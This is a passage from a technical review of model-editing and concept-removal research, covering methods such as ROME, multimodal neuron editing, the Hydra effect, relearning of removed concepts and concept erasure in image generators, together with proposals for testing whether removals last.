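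On a standard test with 10,000 facts, GPT-2 XL gave the new answer 99.8% of the time after a ROME edit, up from 22.2%. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer reached 99.6%, so this score barely distinguishes the two methods. The test also measures side effects, using questions about unrelated facts, but the unedited model answered only 24.2% of these correctly, and the test can't detect damage on questions the model already got wrong.

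Meng and colleagues therefore built a harder dataset of false statements that were unlikely to have appeared in the model's training data. They report that ROME's edits still worked when the prompt was reworded and left other subjects unchanged, while the competing methods achieved only one or the other.

### Teaching a classifier to treat snow as road

The ROME formula comes from earlier work on image generators by Bau and colleagues. Their method let a user replace domes with trees, for example, in every image the generator produced. Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues had already adapted that method to models that recognise pictures in *Editing a classifier by rewriting its prediction rules* (2021).

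Their edit needs one pair of pictures, an original and a copy with one concept altered. The keys come from the altered region just before the chosen layer, and the values come from the same region of the original just after the layer. If the copy shows a car with wooden wheels, the edited layer responds to wooden wheels as it used to respond to ordinary ones. The weight change has the same form as in ROME, with the main direction of the region's keys in place of *k*. The researchers find Λ by gradient descent because the layer may not be linear.

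"Editing a Classifier by Rewriting Its Prediction Rules" describes an edit to an ImageNet classifier that used one pair of images, a photograph of a police van on a road and a copy with the road replaced by a snow texture. The edit lowered the error rate on real photographs of several kinds of vehicle in snow, although the only example had shown a police van. Fine-tuning on the same example did not help.

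To look for side effects, Santurkar and colleagues tested the edited classifier on the 246 ImageNet test pictures that contain snow. Accuracy fell from 92.27% to 91.05%, or three fewer pictures classified correctly. This is a good result, but the classifier may rely more on skis than on snow to name the right category, so the test does not show whether it can still tell snow from a road.

In the second experiment, Santurkar and colleagues studied typographic attacks on a ResNet-50 version of CLIP, using paper notes that read "iPod". They covered one such note on a teapot with a white patch and edited the model to treat the written word as blank. The edit corrected every error the notes had caused in their test. It worked equally well when they made the example by pasting typed text onto a picture of a can opener.

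Fine-tuning several layers also corrected many of these errors, but the model sometimes linked the word "iPod" with the object in the training example, or became worse at recognising real iPods. The weight edit was more precise, though the researchers describe their test set as relatively small. They also removed the effect of only one word, and an attacker could write "pizza" instead. If the model treats "iPod" as blank paper, it has presumably become worse at reading that word, so this edit does not separate reading from classifying either.

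In a larger test, the researchers used other models to find concepts such as wheels or grass in existing pictures and change their appearance. They then measured the share of the resulting errors that were corrected. If the changed pictures cause 40 errors and 25 remain after the model is edited, the share is 15 ÷ 40, or 37.5%. They report that editing consistently corrected a significant share, whereas fine-tuning often caused more errors than it fixed.

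The edit used a single pair of pictures, but finding a layer where it worked took many more. In the larger test, Santurkar and colleagues chose the layer and other settings using 30% of the other altered pictures, and the settings for the snow and iPod experiments came from that test.

### Finding the neurons that write a word

Pan, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *Finding and Editing Multi-Modal Neurons in Pre-Trained Transformers*, edited individual neurons in two vision-language models, LLaVA and InstructBLIP. They had each model write a caption for a photograph and scored every feed-forward neuron for each noun:

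*s* = *o* × (*w* · *u*)

Here *o* is the neuron's activation just before the model writes the noun, and *w* is its value vector. The vector *u* is the noun's entry in the model's output table, which turns the final residual stream into a score for every word. Ignoring a normalisation step, *s* is the amount the neuron itself adds to the noun's score. If the activation is 3 and the match between *w* and *u* is 0.5, the neuron adds 1.5.

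This takes much less computation than the method of Schwettmann and colleagues, because it needs no gradients. But it doesn't measure the effects a neuron has through later layers. A neuron that detects feathers in an early layer and helps later neurons to recognise a bird could get a score near zero, while a neuron that adds the word "bird" at the end of the network would score highly.

The neurons that Pan and colleagues found fit this pattern. For a photograph of a church, their three highest-scoring neurons were in layers 31, 34 and 39 of LLaVA's 40-layer language model, while Schwettmann and colleagues' method chose neurons in layers 24, 9 and 20. Pan and colleagues' top neuron promoted the words "church", "churches" and the German "Kirche". Another promoted "religious" and "Catholic", and the third promoted "Luther" and "Bishop". Changing these neurons to alter how the model describes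 a church could therefore affect how it writes about religion.

Across 1,000 photographs, the new method chose neurons that promote words closer in meaning to the nouns in LLaVA's captions than the neurons chosen by Schwettmann and colleagues' method (0.794 compared with 0.652 on a standard similarity score). Choosing the most active neurons gave 0.236. The comparison is biased towards the new method, because that method can give a neuron a high score for "church" only if the neuron's value vector promotes that word.

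Pan and colleagues then tested whether their method finds the same neurons when the picture changes. Shuffling the patches of a photograph had little effect on which neurons it found. When they compared five different photographs that led to the same noun, more than 20% of the top 100 neurons appeared for all five in LLaVA, and mostly more than 40% in InstructBLIP. With Schwettmann and colleagues' method, the overlap was mostly under 10% in LLaVA and under 30% in InstructBLIP. The new method is more consistent, but many neurons still differed between photographs, so an edit based on one photograph could miss neurons that matter for another.

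In a test of specificity, LLaVA's top ten neurons for a noun averaged a score of 2.333 for related concepts and 0.014 for random ones. This rules out neurons that promote every word equally. The test is less useful for predicting the side effects of an edit, because someone editing "bird" should worry more about changing "duck" and "feather" than a random word.

To test whether the neurons affect captions, the researchers used a photograph of a tree against a blue sky and added random noise to the value vectors of the top five neurons for each noun in its caption. Noise in the "sky" neurons produced a readable caption that didn't mention the sky. Noise in the "branches" neurons produced a string of meaningless syllables, and noise in the "tree" neurons made the model repeat nonsense. The same noise in five random neurons left the caption unchanged. Adding noise to just five neurons can evidently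 remove a word from a caption, but it can also stop the model from writing sentences.

### What determines the size of the edit

Pan and colleagues next replaced the noise with a deliberate change, so that the model would write one word instead of another. To change "bird" to "horse", they adjusted each neuron's value vector from *w* to *w*′ by gradient descent on

loss = *o* × (*w*′ · *u*(bird) − *w*′ · *u*(horse)) + *β* × |*w*′ − *w*|

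The first part falls as the neuron contributes less to "bird" and more to "horse". The second part penalizes the length of the change. For most pictures, the researchers edited the top five neurons, with a penalty weight *β* of 4, a learning rate of 0.001 and 1,000 steps.

This loss often has no minimum. Moving *w*′ further in the same direction lowers the first part at a constant rate equal to *o* times the distance between the two word vectors, while the penalty rises at the constant rate *β*. If the first rate is higher, a larger change always lowers the loss, so the edit grows until the program stops.

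Suppose *o* is 2, *w* is (2, 0), and the word vectors are (3, 0) for "bird" and (0, 4) for "horse". The word vectors are 5 apart, so the first part falls by 2 × 5 = 10 for each unit of change, while the penalty adds 4. With a learning rate of 0.001, each step after the first lengthens the change by 0.001 × (10 − 4) = 0.006. The table shows rounded results:

| Steps | Value vector | Added to "bird" | Added to "horse" | Loss |
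|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (2, 0) | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| 1,000 | (−1.6, 4.8) | −9.6 | 38.4 | −24 |
| 2,000 | (−5.2, 9.6) | −31.2 | 76.8 | −60 |

The learning rate and the number of steps therefore determine the size of the edit. A penalty weight below 10 only slows the edit's growth, and above 10 the best edit is no edit. A penalty on the squared length would have given a definite answer. With the same weight of 4, the best value vector would be (1.25, 1), which adds 7.5 to "bird" and 8 to "horse". When active, the neuron would then favour "horse" only slightly instead of strongly.

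The version published in 2024 kept the same loss and settings. Pan and colleagues (2024) released code, *MM Neurons*, that covers a third model, mPLUG-Owl2. Its instructions explain only how to find the neurons and don't describe a script for the edit. Anyone who repeats the experiment should report the length of the change and vary the number of steps.

The loss also doesn't measure the edit's effect on other inputs. The edit doesn't change the neuron's key, so the same pictures still activate the neuron. If the neuron also responds weakly to aeroplanes, it will now push captions about aeroplanes towards "horse".

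### Recognising a horse or writing "horse"

Pan and colleagues based one edit on a photograph that LLaVA had described as a bird walking on a beach. After the edit, the caption began with a cat or a horse, depending on which was the target. The edit also changed the caption for a second photograph, of a bird standing in a puddle, to a cat sitting in a puddle or a horse in a pond. The caption for a photograph of a river without a bird stayed the same.

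These examples show that the edit affects more than one photograph, but not that the model now mistakes birds for horses. Before editing, InstructBLIP described another photograph as a white cat sleeping in a tree. After an edit from "cat" to "clock", it wrote "a white clock sleeping in a tree", and an edit towards "food" gave "a white food sleeping in a tree". Clocks and food don't sleep, so the rest of each caption still seems to describe the cat.

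Some captions changed to suit the new noun. LLaVA's edited caption described the horse as walking through the water and enjoying the waves, which the original caption had not mentioned. But a language model chooses each word based partly on the words it has already written, so the noun "horse" could have led to this phrase even if the model still recognised a bird. The position of the neurons also suggests that the edit changed the word rather than what the model recognised. High-scoring neurons tend to be in upper layers, after many layers in which the model could already have identified what the picture shows.

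One way to settle the question is to ask the edited model whether the animal in the picture can fly, before it has named the animal. If it recognises a horse, the answer should be no. A linear probe could also show whether signs of a bird remain, but only in layers after the edit, since the edit cannot change earlier ones. Pan and colleagues report neither test. They also give examples of their edits instead of success rates, so how often the method works is unknown.

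Editing only the word may be enough for someone who wants to keep an offensive word out of captions. But an edit that stops a model from calling a female doctor a "nurse" would achieve little if the model then called her a "receptionist", or still represented her as subordinate to the man beside her. The method also works only on single-token words, and it adjusts each neuron separately.

Fang, Bi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Neuron Attributions in Multi-Modal Large Language Models*, developed their own method for finding neurons and used it to edit knowledge in these models. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Attribution and Application of Multiple Neurons in Multimodal Large Language Models*, adjusted the activations of several neurons to improve answers to questions about pictures.

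### Does finding a fact show where to edit it?

Meng and colleagues took the success of ROME as support for their account of where GPT-2 XL stores facts, and many other studies reason in the same way. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Hase and colleagues object that a successful edit does not show that the editor had to change the particular part of the model it changed, or that this was the best part to change. It also doesn't show that edits work better where the evidence for the location is stronger.

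They tested this last point by editing facts at different layers and comparing the success of each edit with the causal tracing results. Tracing did not help identify the best feed-forward layer to edit. They also tried other kinds of edit, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. For one kind, the tracing results were related to the edit's success, but the choice of layer predicted success far better.

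The residual stream plausibly explains why an edit can work from many places in the model. Suppose layer 15 adds 3 to the score for "Seattle", and an editor changes layer 5 so that it adds 6 to the score for "Paris". The model answers "Paris", even though layer 15 still adds 3 to the score for "Seattle". This kind of edit overrides the old association instead of removing it.

Edits can also succeed in many places because the formula can treat any table of weights that turns one list of numbers into another as a memory with keys and values. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) describes ROME edits to several such tables in Mamba, a non-transformer language model. Successfully writing a fact into a table is therefore weak evidence that the model originally stored the fact there.

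Some researchers now choose which layer to edit without causal tracing. For example, *CounterMoral* (2026), a study of editing moral judgements in GPT-2 XL, used ROME at the default layer of an editing library. Santurkar and colleagues had chosen their layer by trying several and measuring the results. If Hase and colleagues are right, trying several layers is the better policy.

Finding where a model stores information can still be useful. Hase and colleagues examined causal tracing of facts in a language model, whereas removing text heads or location heads from CLIP depends on finding the parts that carry the unwanted information.

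A related dispute concerns "knowledge neurons", a term Dai and colleagues introduced in 2022. They wrote a fact as a source, a relation and a target, such as Canada, capital and Ottawa, and claimed that particular feed-forward neurons store it. Their main evidence was that the model became less likely to express the fact when they suppressed those neurons and more likely when they amplified them.

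Niu and colleagues call this account an oversimplification at best in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024). They found that the same methods can also edit grammatical patterns, which few people would call factual knowledge. They think feed-forward weights store complex patterns that affect which word comes next, and that explaining how a model expresses facts also requires studying attention and how layers work together.

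Part of this dispute is about what "knowledge" means, which someone editing a model doesn't need to settle. They need to know whether the model uses the changed fact as it would a learned one, including when the subject goes by another name and when answering other questions. An edit that only makes one word more likely to follow another will fail when the question is worded differently.

### Related facts and repeated edits

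Meng and colleagues acknowledge that ROME edits work in one direction. Editing the model to place the Space Needle in Paris does not add the tower to the landmarks the model lists for Paris. The edit's key comes from the last token of "Space Needle". A prompt that mentions only Paris produces a different key, so the new value has little effect. The editor would need a second edit for the reverse fact, and perhaps more for the tower's country and nearest river.

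Stereotypes are hard to edit this way because they rarely have a single subject. To weaken a link between Islam and terrorism, an editor might have to change the values for "Muslim", "mosque", "Quran" and many personal names, each with its own key. A photograph of a mosque may produce another key, so an edit based on the written word might not change how the model responds to the photograph. ROME also requires a new answer to replace the old one. "Paris" can replace "Seattle", but there is no obvious replacement for "terrorism", since the aim is to have no special link.

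ROME inserts one fact at a time, and each new edit can disturb earlier ones. In the example with two neurons, moving the Space Needle changed the other building's second output from 0 to 2. That building has the key (2, 0). Using ROME again to restore its original output changes the second row of *W* from (1, 3) to (0, 3), and the building's output returns to (2, 0). But the Space Needle's output changes from (2, 5) to (2, 3), which undoes half of the first edit.

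In this case, an editor could satisfy both facts by solving for them together, which gives a second row of (0, 5). Some of the researchers who developed ROME later took this approach in MEMIT, which calculates many edits at once. Satisfying every fact becomes harder as the number of facts grows, because a layer has a limited number of neurons and the keys overlap more. An editor should therefore retest the early edits after making the late ones, as well as facts that no edit was meant to change.

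Other people may also be able to detect the edit. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) shows that they can use the rank-one form of a ROME update to identify which layer was edited. In the example, the update's rows, (0, 0) and (1, 2), are both multiples of (0.5, 1). Adding multiples of one list to every row of a large table can make the rows more alike than those of an unedited layer.

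## Does a removed association stay removed?

An association that seems gone after an edit can return. Other units may hold copies of it, later layers may compensate for the removed part, and further training may rebuild it. In one experiment, deleting half of a language model's neurons destroyed its ability to recognise names, but two more passes through the training data restored nearly all of it. Researchers rarely test whether a removal lasts, even in image generators, where they have put much effort into removing concepts.

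### Copies in other units

Oskin (2026), in *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers*, measured how many units share the same work in a small language model with 12 layers and 125 million parameters. People can read the model's units more easily than ordinary neurons. Each unit combines two detectors, A and B, which output numbers between 0 and 1. Half of the units multiply A by B, so they are active only if both detectors are. The others multiply A by 1 − B, so they are active if A is active and B is not. If A detects "king" at 0.9 and B detects "France" at 0.8, the first kind of unit outputs 0.72 and the second outputs 0.18.

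Zeroing any one of the units that multiply A by B hardly changed the model's predictions, but zeroing all of them raised its loss by 0.65 nats. That increase roughly halves the probability that the model typically gives the correct next token.

This could mean that many units do the same thing, or that each does a small part of something larger. To find out which, Oskin replaced the combined output of these units in one layer with a simplified version built from a limited number of directions. A single direction can replace 180 units that all add the same vector, but replacing 20 units that each add a different vector takes 20 directions.

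In the first layer, four directions restored 95% of the lost performance, and each operation had about 180 copies. In the tenth and eleventh layers, the replacement needed about 256 directions, and each operation depended on 15 to 40 units, none of which could reproduce it alone. Deleting one unit will therefore leave most of the concept in place in either part of the network, because the first layer still has the other copies and the later layers still have the other units that contribute to the operation.

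### Training a model with separable units

Oskin then tried to prevent this sharing during training, by adding a penalty on detectors that are active together:

penalty = *λ* × the average of *R*(*i*, *j*)² over all pairs of detectors

*R* is the correlation between two detectors, and *λ* sets the strength. A pair with a correlation of 0.9 contributes 0.81 to the average, and one with a correlation of 0.1 contributes 0.01, so training mainly separates the most strongly correlated pairs.

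At the penalty's highest strength, the typical correlation fell from 0.51 to 0.016, and the average number of later units that read a given concept fell from 21 to 1.4. The model did not become worse at predicting text. Its accuracy on LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can supply the last word of a passage, was 23.9% with the penalty and 23.2% without it.

The penalty let Oskin change a concept by editing a single unit, instead of a group of units that were active together (median size 562). It also made side effects at least ten times smaller on text where the edited units were inactive.

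The figure 562 comes from Oskin's own design without the penalty, not from an ordinary transformer. Oskin thinks ordinary transformers probably reuse concepts in a similar way, but their groups could be larger or smaller. He trained only one model for each setting. His edits made chosen words more likely, and he did not remove an association or train the edited model further.

A low correlation also does not guarantee that each concept has only one unit. Suppose one unit detects gulls at sea and another detects gulls on land. They are hardly ever active together, so the penalty would leave both in place, and an editor who deleted one would still have to find the other. Oskin reports that the penalty spreads abstract concepts more widely. Separable units are easier to change one at a time, but the editor still has to find every relevant unit.

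The penalty may make a model worse at handling unfamiliar combinations of concepts, because reusing concepts may help with them. Oskin did not test this.

### Layers that make up for a loss

Even if an editor removes every copy in one layer, later layers can respond to the loss. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues studied this in *The Hydra Effect* (2023), using a language model with 7 billion parameters and 32 layers. They gave it 1,209 factual prompts, such as which sport Honus Wagner played, and looked at the score of its top answer.

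The researchers measured each layer's importance in two ways. The direct effect is the amount that the layer's own output adds to the score. The total effect is the change in the score when that output is replaced with the layer's output for a different prompt. In most layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as large because the replacement also deprives later layers of information.

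When the researchers replaced the output of attention layer 18, for example, attention layer 20 added more to the answer than before. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when someone cut one off. Some feed-forward layers near the end of the model, which normally lower the score of the top answer, also lowered it less after the replacement.

Suppose an attention layer adds 4 to the score for "baseball", other layers add 6, and the late feed-forward layers subtract 3, for a total of 7. Removing that attention layer should leave 3. But if another attention layer now adds 1.5 more, and the feed-forward layers subtract only 1.7, the total is 5.8. The score has recovered 2.8 of the 4 points, or 70%.

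McGrath and colleagues found about the same share in the middle layers, where compensation was strongest. Compensation was also predictable from the direct effect, which explained 92% of its variation across prompts in layer 23. It usually did not restore the whole score, so ablations still had some effect.

Earlier researchers had suspected that this behaviour comes from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network and so would encourage backups. McGrath and colleagues found the behaviour in a model trained without dropout, so dropout is not necessary for it. They conjecture that ordinary training sometimes breaks parts of a network by accident, which also encourages backups.

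When a component is ablated, others can compensate for it and make it look unimportant even if it matters, as Gandelsman and colleagues found in CLIP. Editing a component to remove a stereotype may therefore change the model's answers much less than that component's own contribution suggests.

The 70% figure may not apply to such an edit, however, because McGrath and colleagues removed the output of whole layers, not of neurons for one concept. They list compensation for individual features as an open question. The effect is immediate, since it requires no change to the weights. An editor can therefore detect it by measuring the model's final answers, but will miss it if they check only the edited layer.

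### Training that rebuilds a concept

Further training can undo an edit that worked at first. Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, trained small language models to find the names of people, places and organisations in news text, then tried to remove the concept of place names.

They compared each neuron's average activation on place names with its average on other words, and ranked the neurons by the size of the difference. They set the weights of the top half to zero and retrained the model on the original task. The table shows F1 scores, where 1 is perfect. F1 combines the share of the names marked by the model that are correct with the share of real names that it finds. An epoch is one pass through the training data.

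| Model and neurons removed | Before | After removal | 2 epochs later | 8 epochs later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, place-name neurons | 0.937 | 0.034 | 0.915 | 0.928 |
| DistilGPT2, place-name neurons | 0.434 | 0.385 | 0.454 | 0.507 |
| DistilGPT2, random neurons | 0.443 | 0.219 | 0.330 | 0.453 |

After the removal, DistilBERT lost nearly all of its ability, then regained most of it within two epochs of training. The score covers all kinds of names, but performance on place names alone fell by a similar proportion.

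The concept also seemed to move between layers. Before the edit, the last layer of DistilBERT contained 22% of the neurons most specific to place names. After retraining, it contained 9%, and layer 4's share had risen from 14% to 20%. Part of this shift was probably unavoidable, because the edit had removed more neurons from the layers where the concept was strongest. The method also ranks neurons only relative to one another, so it would find a "most specific" group even if no neuron represented the concept well.

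Single neurons give more direct evidence. One neuron in layer 5 of DistilBERT originally responded most to a mixture of words that included "1970", "Bronze" and "Egyptian". After two epochs, its top words included "Palestinian", "Venezuelan" and "Damascus". After eight, they included "Maltese" and "Malaysian", but also "Bronze" and "Egyptian" again. The neuron had taken on something close to the removed concept without losing its earlier role. Removing the concept a second time would be harder, because deleting this neuron would also damage that earlier role.

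Lo and colleagues found that neurons that relearned a removed concept tended to have responded to similar concepts before, though they warn that the relationship is unclear. If it holds, someone editing a model could monitor such neurons during later training. Lo and colleagues also suggest that a model may have to be edited repeatedly during retraining, but repeated edits can interfere with one another, as happens with the editing method ROME.

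These results are weaker evidence about unwanted associations than they first appear. The edit removed half of the neurons, far more than anyone would delete to weaken a stereotype. In DistilGPT2, removing random neurons did much more damage than removing the place-name neurons, so the ranking had evidently not found the neurons this model needed most. Lo and colleagues point out that the model recovered faster after losing the place-name neurons, but that removal had also done much less damage.

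The retraining also taught the concept directly, since its labels marked every place name. The models' original training for this task had taken only three epochs. DistilBERT's recovery in two epochs therefore does not show how much of the old concept had survived, because the model may have learned much of the task again from the labels. Ordinary fine-tuning data, such as recipes or computer code, would give a model far less to rebuild the concept from.

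When Marks and colleagues retrained their biography classifier, its reliance on gender did not return, but they trained only the linear probe and kept the gender features at zero throughout. Lo and colleagues retrained the language model itself, so other neurons could take over. Whether an association returns may therefore depend on how much of the network can change and on whether the edit stays in place during training.

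### Concept removal in image generators

Many methods for removing concepts are meant for image generators, which can produce nudity, violence or copyrighted characters on request. These models start with random noise and turn it into a picture, using vectors from a text prompt as a guide. If a removal fails, the concept is often visible in the picture.

In *ESSI*, Baker (2026) removed objects such as birds and horses from pictures made by SDXL-Turbo. The method uses a sparse autoencoder on one block of the network. It first looks for features that account for a larger share of the activation on the chosen object than on other objects. It then keeps the smallest group that lets a linear probe find the object almost as well as with all the features.

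To remove the object, the method changes each chosen feature's activation from *z* to

*z*′ = *γ* × *m* × *z*

where *m* is the feature's average activation over pictures of the object, and *γ* is zero or negative. It then subtracts the difference from the block's output *h*:

*h*′ = *h* − the sum over the chosen features of (*z* − *z*′) × *d*

where *d* is the feature's direction. Suppose a bird feature has an activation of 2 and an average of 0.5. With *γ* at 0, the new activation is 0, and the method subtracts 2*d*. With *γ* at −3, the new activation is −3 × 0.5 × 2 = −3, and the method subtracts 5*d*. It does not change places in the picture where the feature is inactive. It also leaves the autoencoder's reconstruction error in place, along with any part of the concept in it.

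Baker chose *γ* with a second linear probe, trained on the original activations. He used the weakest edit that made this probe miss the object in at least 95% of the places where it had found it before. If no allowed edit did this, he used the strongest one. But an edit can make an old probe fail without removing the information. In the example, the value is now −3 in places with a bird and 0 in places without one, and a new probe could use this difference to find every bird.

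Baker warns that the check covers only the edited block, and that later blocks and the text input can restore the concept. For example, if the prompt asks for a bird, the later blocks still receive that request. He therefore also tested the finished pictures, using 20 objects in 50 styles. With the automatically chosen strength, an image classifier no longer recognised the target in 67.6% of the pictures that should have shown it, but still recognised the other objects in 99.0% of their pictures.

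The classifier therefore found the object in about a third of the target pictures, although the method was meant to hide it almost completely from the probe. This is consistent with the warning but does not prove that later blocks restored the object. The strongest edit may have missed the 5% target for some objects, or a few unedited traces may have been enough.

When Baker chose the strength by generating and checking pictures instead, the success rate rose to 82.7%. The check on activations takes less compute, but it was a poor substitute. SAeUron, an earlier method that also searches by generating and checking pictures, reached 93.7%.

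In *SHIFT*, Konovalova, Idrisov and Alanov (2026) worked on the text route instead. Their method is unrelated to the procedure of the same name by Marks and colleagues. They used Flux.1, an image generator with 12 billion parameters, in which vectors for the prompt and the picture pass together through a series of blocks. They found a concept's direction using pairs of prompts with and without the concept, then subtracted that direction from the prompt's vectors in 19 blocks. They also steered a separate vector that summarises the whole prompt.

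One test removed the cartoon dog Snoopy. The second column of the table shows CLIP's score for how well the pictures matched prompts for Snoopy, which was 28.01 before any steering. The other columns show how far pictures of other subjects moved from the unedited model's, using a measure called FID, where 0 means no difference. The summary vector was steered even at a strength of 0.

| Strength | Match with Snoopy prompts | Change in Mickey Mouse | Change in dogs | Change in legislators |
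|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26.51 | 25.00 | 15.72 | 11.83 |
| 10 | 23.44 | 39.22 | 28.72 | 30.12 |
| 20 | 18.74 | 51.71 | 37.15 | 40.40 |
| 25 | 16.70 | 62.32 | 41.07 | 50.07 |

Stronger removal of Snoopy changed the other pictures more, and the same pattern held for SpongeBob and Pikachu. A changed picture is not necessarily worse, and most subjects still matched their prompts nearly as well as before. Mickey's match score fell from 26.63 to 25.84 between the lowest and highest strengths. The score for legislators fell the most, from 21.89 to 20.65, so side effects were not limited to similar characters.

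The researchers can reduce such effects with a gate, which weakens the steering when the prompt has little to do with the concept. With the gate, increasing the strength again improved the removal slightly and hardly changed the other pictures further. But at these settings, which removed Snoopy more thoroughly, all five other subjects had already changed more than in any row of the table.

Konovalova and colleagues tested the removal of nudity on 4,703 prompts, only one of which contained the word "nudity". A detector found 612 exposed body parts in the original model's pictures and 105 after steering. Steering therefore reduced nudity even on prompts unlike those used to define the direction, but did not eliminate it.

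The researchers say that their method does not remove the concept from the weights. They intend it for models that a company runs on its own computers, where users cannot turn the steering off. Changing the weights does not guarantee that a concept stays removed either, since researchers have recovered concepts that earlier work had described as erased from image generators.

### What a test of permanence needs

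A good test starts by training a new linear probe on the edited model's activations. Baker used a probe trained before the edit, and Konovalova and colleagues adjusted their steering with classifiers that were also trained beforehand. Lo and colleagues came closest to this test, because they repeated their search for place-name neurons after retraining. Even a new linear probe can miss information in a more complicated form. For example, words still formed male and female groups after a gender direction was removed.

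The test should also cover every form of input the model accepts, including pictures of words and, for some models, speech. The studies by Oskin, McGrath and colleagues, and Lo and colleagues used only text, and the tests on image generators relied on written prompts.

After this, researchers should fine-tune the edited model for an ordinary purpose and repeat the measurements at intervals. The training data should not contain the association, or its return would be weak evidence about the edit. None of the five studies reports such a test in its main results. Lo and colleagues did train their models further, but on labels for the concept they had removed.

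Fine-tuning can also cause a problem for steering, because it changes the activations and the old direction may no longer fit. Konovalova and colleagues have some indirect evidence that the old direction can still work. They took the nudity direction from a fast version of Flux.1 and used it on a slower version. Detections fell from 605 to 156, compared with 152 for a direction from the slower version itself. However, the two versions are closely related, and fine-tuning could change a model in other ways.

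The last part is a comparison with a model that never learned the association. Researchers could train both models on examples of the association and measure how quickly they learn it. If the edited model needs 200 training steps and the other needs 2,000, the edit probably left much of the association in place. If both need about 2,000, the edit worked nearly as well as never teaching the association. Without this comparison, nobody can tell whether the edited model is recovering the association or learning it from scratch. None of the five studies reports such a comparison in its main results.

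Such a model is expensive to make because someone has to filter the original data and repeat the training. Filtering is especially hard for stereotypes, which can appear in millions of ordinary sentences. A cheaper test would be to teach one copy of a model an invented association, remove it, and compare that copy with an untouched one. However, an association learned late from a few examples may be easier to remove than one learned throughout training.
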